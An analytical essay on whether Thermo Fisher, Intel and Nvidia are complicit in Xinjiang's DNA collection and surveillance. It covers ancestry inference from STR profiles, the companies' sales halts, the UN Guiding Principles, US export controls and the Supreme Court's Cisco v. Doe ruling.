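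The website's wording has an innocent reading. A kit identifies individuals best if the sites it tests vary a lot among the people in the database. To work out how likely a chance match is, a laboratory also has to know how common each repeat number is in the population those people come from. A manufacturer would therefore test a kit on Uyghurs and Tibetans even if no customer cared about ethnicity. But an analyst also needs these frequencies to infer ancestry.

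Suppose, using invented groups and numbers, that at every site one version, or allele, makes up 55 per cent of the copies in group A and 45 per cent in group B. Finding that allele on one copy is 55/45, or about 1.22, times as likely if the person belongs to A as if they belong to B. Finding the other allele favours B by the same factor. If the sites are independent, the analyst multiplies these ratios to get the likelihood ratio for the whole profile.

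A typical member of A, tested at 20 sites, has the allele on 22 of their 40 copies and lacks it on 18. The four extra copies give a likelihood ratio of (55/45)⁴, or about 2.2. The table repeats the calculation for more sites. The last column gives the probability that the person belongs to A, assuming half of the possible people do.

| Sites tested | Copies with the allele | Likelihood ratio for A | Probability of A |
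|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 of 40 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 100 | 110 of 200 | 55 | 98% |
| 200 | 220 of 400 | about 3,060 | over 99.9% |

With 20 sites, about as many as in a kit, the result is only weak evidence. If one in ten of the possible people belonged to A, a ratio of 2.2 would raise the probability from 10 to about 20 per cent. With 200 sites, the same small difference at each site would make the result nearly conclusive.

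Real STRs have many alleles rather than two, and some separate groups much better than others, so an actual kit could do better or worse than this. It should be better at telling Uyghurs from Han than Manchus from Han, because Uyghurs have considerable western Eurasian ancestry.

Thermo Fisher's statement is therefore correct about the kit itself, which produces pairs of numbers without an ethnic label. Few alleles, if any, belong to only one people. But the statement is misleading if it means that the numbers contain no information about ethnicity, because an analyst with the right frequency tables can infer something about ethnicity from them. The police researcher may have been doing this, but the Associated Press does not report how often the method was right. Even a method that does better than chance across thousands of profiles can be wrong about many individuals.

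Police do not need DNA to find out a registered resident's ethnicity. The 2017 guidelines required staff to check the ethnicity on each person's household record, and police filed DNA under the same identity number. Inferring ancestry is more useful for an unidentified sample, such as blood at a crime scene. But this inference requires reference profiles labeled by ethnicity, and the campaign's profiles could be linked to that label, so the campaign could have improved the method even if nobody intended it to.

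### The 2019 halt in Xinjiang

Thermo Fisher announced in February 2019 that it would stop selling "human identification technology" in Xinjiang. The announcement followed more than a year of unanswered questions and an exposé in the New York Times, according to Human Rights Watch's *Thermo Fisher's Necessary, But Insufficient, Step in China* (2019). The company attributed the decision to "fact-specific assessments" and said it recognised the importance of considering how customers used, or might use, its products.

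Accounts differ on what Thermo Fisher stopped selling in Xinjiang. CECC's *Commissioners Ask Thermo Fisher if Products Involved in Human Rights Abuses* (2022), a letter from the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, cites the Wall Street Journal's account that the company would stop "selling or servicing genetic sequencers" in the region. A shareholder proposal reproduced in PRI's *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Thermo Fisher Scientific Inc* quotes a narrower statement that the company ceased "any new sales of HID [human identification] products to Xinjiang Public Security Bureaus" in March 2019.

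The narrower wording would have let the company fill existing orders, or sell to a laboratory in Xinjiang that did not belong to a public security bureau. It also leaves out servicing, which police would need for the machines they already had. None of the versions covers the rest of China.

Xinjiang's police kept buying Thermo Fisher equipment after the company halted sales there. Mind Matters' *U.S.-Made DNA ID Equipment Is Being Sold to Xinjiang's Police* (2021) summarises contracts and procurement documents obtained by the New York Times, which show that Chinese companies sold at least $521,165 of the equipment to eight agencies in the region between May 2019 and June 2021. Thermo Fisher said it had processes to stop its authorised distributors from reselling to the Xinjiang authorities, and Casper later told Congress that neither the company nor any authorised distributor had sold to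 the bodies named in the newspaper's data. Both accounts can be true if the resellers were outside Thermo Fisher's authorised network. In that case, the halt stopped the sales the company controlled but did not keep its products from the police.

Biometric Update called such resales a legal way around the American restrictions. That was true only until October 2019, when the Entity List rule began to cover resales to Xinjiang's police. Even then, the rule might still not have covered kits made outside the United States.

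The Associated Press reports, without giving a reason, that Thermo Fisher stopped sales in Xinjiang in 2021. The company's statements and accounts from the time all put the decision in early 2019, and there is no known announcement of a second halt in 2021. The AP probably used the later date because the last of these documented purchases came to light that year. The company ended its own new sales to the region's police in 2019, but its products kept arriving until at least June 2021.

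### Tibet and the rest of China

A similar dispute followed in Tibet. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, estimated in September 2022 that police in the Tibet Autonomous Region had collected roughly 900,000 to 1.2 million DNA samples since June 2016, covering a quarter to a third of the population. Human Rights Watch found that officials had taken blood from kindergarten children. The Intercept reported that police in the region agreed in August 2022 to buy more than $160,000 worth of Thermo Fisher kits and spare parts.

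In his reply to Congress, Casper argued that this order was far too small for mass collection, since it would cover about 4,000 samples a year. He also said the company had made no other substantial deliveries in the region. Citizen Lab's estimate, which works out at 150,000 to 200,000 samples a year, supports his argument about the order's size. At the same cost per sample, all the known purchases in Xinjiang after the halt would have covered only about 13,000 people.

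His argument is weaker for the analyser that Tibet's police sought in 2021. Running one eight-hour shift each working day, it could process up to about 25,000 samples a year, six times as many as the kits would cover. Such machines also accept other companies' kits, so they could have processed more samples than Thermo Fisher sold kits for.

Thermo Fisher decided in mid-2023, months after that defence, to stop selling human identification products in Tibet, and disclosed the decision in January 2024. Axios' *Thermo Fisher halts DNA collection kit sales in Tibet* (2024) reports that the company cited "a number of factors" and maintained that its sales had been consistent with routine forensic work. Investors and Tibetan campaigners had been pressing the company. According to Tibet Rights Collective, the pledge covers both direct sales and sales through third parties, and the company agreed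 to keep discussing how it would carry out its commitments in Tibet and Xinjiang. The investors withdrew their proposal for an annual human rights assessment, which ICCR lists as "withdrawn for agreement".

Wang, a China specialist at Human Rights Watch, and Moreau, a Belgian bioinformatician, welcomed both halts but objected that police DNA collection is a national project (Wang and Moreau, 2024). They estimated that the national police database may hold more than 140 million profiles, a tenth of China's population. They wanted Thermo Fisher to stop all sales to Chinese police and forensic laboratories until independent auditors had checked its customers and published the results.

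The company has not done so. The Associated Press found that it promoted its kits at a Chinese police trade show in 2025. Thermo Fisher's *Ethics* page, updated in July 2026, says the company also began asking third-party distributors in 2025 to answer questions and certify their compliance on labour and human rights. This could help with the reseller problem, but the page doesn't mention police customers or DNA kits, and a distributor's certificate would not bind a reseller outside the network.

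Thermo Fisher's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists votes only on directors, executive pay and auditors, so shareholders had no chance to vote on the matter that year. The company told Pema and Wangchuk (2024), for *US biotech firm halts sales of DNA collection kits in Tibet*, that it does not disclose sales by business, so outsiders cannot follow them. A widely cited $400 million fall in its China sales for 2025 reflected tariffs, pricing and a weak market.

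In October 2026 the United States barred imports from the Chinese genomics companies BGI Group, BGI Genomics and MGI Tech unless importers can prove that no forced labour was involved. Officials had determined that the three help Xinjiang's government monitor minorities with genetic data, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026). All three reject the allegations, and MGI plans to challenge its listing, according to Ma's *3 Chinese genomics companies strongly oppose US blacklisting* (2026). The measure restricts what these companies can sell in the United States but does not affect Thermo Fisher's sales to police elsewhere in China.

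## Are the suppliers responsible? The arguments and the law

The charge against Intel, Nvidia and Thermo Fisher is complicity, meaning that they share responsibility for what Xinjiang's police did because they contributed to it. The charge depends on four premises, and a company can rebut it by refuting any one of them.

1. The company's product reached the police.
2. The company knew, or should have known, what the police would do with it.
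3. The product made a difference.
4. The company could have acted otherwise.

The usual standard for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011 and which are not legally binding. Under the Principles, a company *causes* a harm when its own conduct produces it, and *contributes* to a harm when its conduct helps or encourages someone else to do it. A harm can also be *directly linked* to a company's products through a business relationship, even if the company did not contribute to it. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop and help repair the damage. If there is only a direct link, the company should use its influence over its business partner and consider ending the relationship if that fails, but the Principles don't require it to compensate the victims. None of the three suppliers ran the camps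 or the police databases, so the dispute is about whether they contributed to the harm or were only linked to it.

Legal complicity is narrower. The commentary to the Principles summarises the international criminal standard as "knowingly providing practical assistance or encouragement that has a substantial effect" on a crime, so it is usually not enough that a supplier should have known. In a well-known precedent from 1946, a British military court in Hamburg convicted Bruno Tesch, the owner of a pest control firm, and his deputy for supplying Zyklon B, a standard pesticide, to concentration camps. The central question was whether the men knew that the SS was killing people with it. The court acquitted the firm's technician, who had no power over the sales. The allegations against the American companies are far less grave, but the same reasoning applies, and a product's legitimate uses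 do not protect a seller who knows it is being used to commit a crime.

### Reach and resale

Thermo Fisher meets the first premise most clearly, because it sold DNA equipment to the regional public security bureau. Intel and Nvidia chips usually passed through distributors and computer makers such as Sugon. American chips certainly reached a government computing center in Urumqi, and an Intel logo appeared on a screen in a district office there, but the chipmakers may never have dealt with the final user.

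All three companies have said that they cannot control or monitor everything that happens to their products. This is true of a single chip or box of chemicals, but it is a much less convincing defence of a partnership. Intel helped Hisign improve its fingerprint readers, and Nvidia worked with the big camera makers, so both dealt directly with firms that supplied the police.

Companies can also refuse customers. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego said that Nvidia had put Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought its chips, on a no-sell list. In *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, published in the newsletter Decoding Fox News (2026), Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answers only that the reason was not Megaspeed's ownership. A no-sell list can't stop every resale, but it lets a manufacturer cut off an intermediary it has grounds to suspect.

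At the same hearing, Huang told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, but said the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). In his prepared statement, he said Nvidia had not knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them to China (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang's admission helps the resale defence for past sales because it confirms that chips leave the manufacturer's control. But it weakens the defence for future sales, because Nvidia now has to plan for smuggling that its chief executive believes is happening.

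### What the companies knew

The best argument for Intel and Nvidia is that a company selling millions of identical processors cannot be expected to foresee what each one will do. It covers most of their sales in China, but it doesn't apply to a DNA kit that Thermo Fisher advertised as made for China's national police database, or to a fingerprint reader that, according to Intel, a police bureau had tested.

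Still, a supplier can know that the police use its product without knowing that they will abuse it. The FBI also uses Thermo Fisher's kits, but the police in Xinjiang were sampling a whole population. Whatever Thermo Fisher had understood before, it had specific notice about the Xinjiang police for 20 months, from Human Rights Watch's first letter in June 2017 until it halted sales there in February 2019.

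Intel and Nvidia received comparable notice about the Urumqi center only in late 2020, from the New York Times and then from Congress. By then Sugon had built both machines. The argument that they should have known earlier is stronger for their partnerships with the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, which had large public contracts in Xinjiang that anyone checking on them could have found.

Two House committees questioned Huang under oath on 1 December 2026, mainly about espionage and smuggling. By the committees' count, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). The main account of what he said about Xinjiang comes from John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China's Communist Party. In a statement that day, published as the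 Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), he said that Huang "claimed to have no knowledge of the CCP's genocide in Xinjiang". Three days later the committee published the transcript with a list of key excerpts. According to the committee's caption to one excerpt, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang would still sell chips to a company involved in a genocide if the sale were legal.

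Both are paraphrases by critics who were pressing Congress that month to pass tighter export controls. Moolenaar's wording also leaves it unclear whether Huang denied knowing about the camps or declined to accept the word "genocide". The US government has used that word since January 2021, and China rejects it.

Huang's memory is poor evidence of what Nvidia knew. The 2020 letter from Congress about the Urumqi center was addressed to him as chief executive, so the company has had notice since then, even if he did not read it or has forgotten it. American export rules also define knowledge broadly, to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids the facts.

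### Whether the products mattered

The chip makers and Thermo Fisher may have contributed to different wrongs. The recorded reasons for detention in Aksu had nothing to do with genetics, so Thermo Fisher's equipment probably had little effect on who went to the camps. But collecting DNA from millions of people who could not realistically refuse is wrong in itself, and the police needed equipment like this to use the samples. The chips are alleged to have contributed to surveillance and detention. Their effect is harder to isolate, because of the arrest quotas and because only some of the work, mainly recognising faces in video, needed powerful chips.

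Suppliers can argue that the police would have bought from someone else. This is doubtful for chips, because according to Millward and Peterson, China still lacked viable substitutes in 2020, three years after the mass detentions began. The argument is stronger for DNA equipment, because Promega and others sold similar products. But if every American supplier could use this excuse, none would be responsible for what they made possible together. The criminal standard avoids this problem because it depends on whether the help had a substantial effect, which it can have even if someone else would have provided it.

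A related objection is that restrictions speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. Gallego quoted Huang as telling investors in May 2025 that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad and weakens America's position" (quoted in Decoding Fox News). Huang may be right, and a government should weigh this when it decides how much to restrict. But it is a weak answer to the charge of complicity, because it concerns who will dominate the chip market in future rather than what past sales helped the police to do. It also gives some support to the third premise, since cutting off American chips can help Chinese manufacturers only if their customers had been relying on those chips.

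### What else they could have done

Thermo Fisher stopped its own new sales to Xinjiang's police about eight months before the October 2019 rule required a licence for such sales. IBM says it prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet in 2015. Suppliers could therefore refuse these customers, and Thermo Fisher kept its much larger business in the rest of China after doing so. Intel and Nvidia would have found this harder with chips that passed through other companies, but they could have declined to work with particular surveillance firms or asked where those firms' cameras were going.

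The companies often answer that their sales were lawful. Under the Guiding Principles, this is not a complete defence, because a company's responsibility to respect human rights goes beyond obeying national law. One can reasonably argue that companies are not well placed to run a foreign policy, and that a clear government rule treats competitors equally. But the Associated Press reported in October 2025 that, under five administrations of both parties, the US government had repeatedly allowed and even helped American firms to sell technology to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance companies. A company could fairly have taken this as encouragement. Washington therefore shares the blame, but a supplier with specific information about its customer could still have refused to sell.

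Companies also face pressure from China. In a letter in December 2021, Intel told its suppliers to make sure its supply chain used no labour, goods or services from Xinjiang, citing restrictions imposed by several governments. Chinese state media and social media users attacked the letter, and the singer Wang Junkai stopped promoting the company's products. On 23 December Intel apologised in Chinese to its customers, partners and the public. It said it had written the passage to comply with American law, not to express a position. On the same day President Biden signed the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which presumes that goods from Xinjiang were made with forced labour and bars their import unless the importer proves otherwise.

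Intel earned about a quarter of its revenue in China, so it had a lot of business to lose. The letter concerned buying from Xinjiang and didn't cover sales to the police there. A public refusal to sell could have provoked a similar reaction, although a company can also drop a customer quietly.

On the Guiding Principles' scale, Thermo Fisher's sales to Xinjiang's police after June 2017 look most like contribution, because the company had notice, knew the customer and controlled the sales. Work on AI cameras with Hikvision and Dahua comes fairly close to contribution, though it depends on how much any resulting improvements were used in Xinjiang. A processor that reached a police office through an ordinary computer maker amounts to a direct link at most.

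### Export law before and after 2019

Before 2019, the main American limit on selling technology to Chinese police was a February 1990 law that followed the Tiananmen Square killings of June 1989. It suspended licences for exporting "crime control and detection" equipment to China. The government defined this equipment with a list of product types, which included handcuffs and fingerprint equipment but not ordinary processors, servers, GPUs or DNA kits. An American company could not get a licence to sell Chinese police a fingerprint reader, but it could sell a general-purpose processor to a Chinese company that made fingerprint readers. The law suited a time when police bought specialised equipment, but it did not cover the ordinary computers that newer surveillance systems run on.

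Since 2019 the main restrictions have come from two further controls. The Entity List restricts sales to named buyers, and since October 2022 a performance threshold has restricted sales of powerful AI chips to any buyer in China. The main threshold is a score of 4,800. Officials calculate a chip's score by multiplying its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of binary digits (bits) in each number it works on. The table gives the scores of four Nvidia chips that appear in the evidence from Xinjiang and elsewhere in China, based on the company's published speeds for 16-bit numbers.

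| Chip | Where it appears | Score | Above 4,800? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4060 Ti | Permitted by the Yanqi school's contract | 88 × 16 = about 1,400 | No |
| Tesla V100 | Urumqi center's 2019 machine | 125 × 16 = 2,000 | No |
| A100 | State telecommunications institute's contract | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | Yes |
| H100 | Data centers planned in Xinjiang and Qinghai | 989 × 16 = about 15,800 | Yes |

The V100 GPU from the Urumqi center would therefore fall below the main performance limit today. It also falls outside the lower limits that apply to some chips with a lot of computing power in a small area. Nvidia could sell it without a licence to a Chinese server company that is not on the Entity List. If that company then sold the finished machine to one of Xinjiang's listed police bureaus, the sale would need a licence. But American officials would struggle to detect a sale between two Chinese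 parties inside China, and Nvidia would generally be liable only if it knew or had reason to know about it. An Intel server processor could take the same route. The performance limits and the Entity List each cover some sales that the other misses, but neither stops an ordinary chip from reaching the police through an unlisted intermediary.

Companies can also sell chips above the threshold to China if the US government grants a licence. In November 2026 a House committee said that Washington had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). That is almost eight times the 115,000 chips that companies had planned to install in Xinjiang and Qinghai. Some of the approvals were for companies that the Pentagon lists as allegedly backed by China's military. That list is separate from the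 Entity List and does not itself require an export licence. The 900,000 figure counts approved sales rather than deliveries and covers all of China, so it is not evidence of sales to Xinjiang's police. But the approvals make it harder to argue that the US government considers such chips too dangerous for China to have.

The US government has also used a listing in diplomatic negotiations. In a Federal Register rule of 5 June 2020, the Commerce Department added the Institute of Forensic Science, part of China's Ministry of Public Security, and eight companies to the Entity List, citing human rights abuses in Xinjiang. The ministry's researchers had sought patents on sorting people by ethnicity from their DNA. China complained that the listing obstructed cooperation on drugs. The department removed the institute in November 2023, just after Biden and Xi Jinping met in California, as part of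 an arrangement under which China would act against exporters of the chemicals used to make fentanyl. The trade was defensible, because fentanyl was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year, but the removal did not establish that the institute had stopped doing what got it listed. A sale to the institute by a supplier such as Thermo Fisher that had needed a licence in October 2023 no longer needed one that December, even though the institute did not have to change its conduct.

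### Cisco v. Doe

Export law lets the government punish a company but does not compensate victims. Until 2026, their most promising route to compensation was a lawsuit over another Chinese surveillance system. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sued the American network equipment maker Cisco in 2011. They alleged that Cisco had developed customised software called Golden Shield at its California offices and sold it to the Chinese authorities, who used it to find, arrest and torture believers. Scheffer (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, identifies the plaintiffs as thirteen Chinese nationals and one American. One woman said officers referred to information from the system while beating her with an electric baton.

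Cisco disputed the allegations, and no court decided whether they were true. A federal district court dismissed the complaint, and an appeals court revived most of it in 2023. The Supreme Court ended the federal claims on 23 June 2026.

The plaintiffs relied on two laws. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 allows foreigners to sue in federal court over violations of international law. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) the Supreme Court had limited these suits to three eighteenth-century offences (piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors), but left room for judges to recognise a few modern ones. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 lets victims sue an individual who subjects them to torture under a foreign state's authority.

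In *Cisco v. Doe*, six of the nine justices voted to "close the door that Sosa cracked", as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) reports. Courts may no longer add to the three old offences, so they cannot allow claims for aiding other violations either. The majority reasoned that Congress is better placed to weigh the consequences for foreign policy. The Court also held that the torture act does not cover those who help torturers, because it mentions only those who "subject" someone to torture. Justices Kagan and Jackson agreed with the majority on that point, and only Justice Sotomayor dissented.

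In her dissent on the older statute, joined by Kagan and Jackson, Sotomayor accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it and of shutting out virtually every future victim. This fairly describes the practical effect. The law firm White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026) notes that plaintiffs rarely won such cases but sometimes obtained settlements worth millions of dollars, which may now shrink. Scheffer counts 300 suits under the statute by 2022, of which 52 succeeded. The ruling therefore removes a source of pressure on companies more than it prevents judgments against them.

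The Falun Gong plaintiffs alleged that Cisco had customised its product for the persecution. A Uyghur plaintiff would have had a harder case against a chip maker that sold standard processors. If the claim against Cisco cannot go to trial, a claim over those processors would fail under the same laws. So would a claim over DNA kits sold to Xinjiang's police, however strong the evidence of what the seller knew.

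Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, argues that the Court has cleared the way for American companies to help repressive governments. This overstates the ruling's effect a little, since a company that knowingly supplies a listed police bureau without a licence still risks prosecution and heavy fines. He also notes that victims can still try state courts and courts in other countries, including for aiding and abetting. Congress could create the missing right to sue. Time limits for any new claim may already have run out, because the best-documented sales to Xinjiang's police took place in the years up to 2021.
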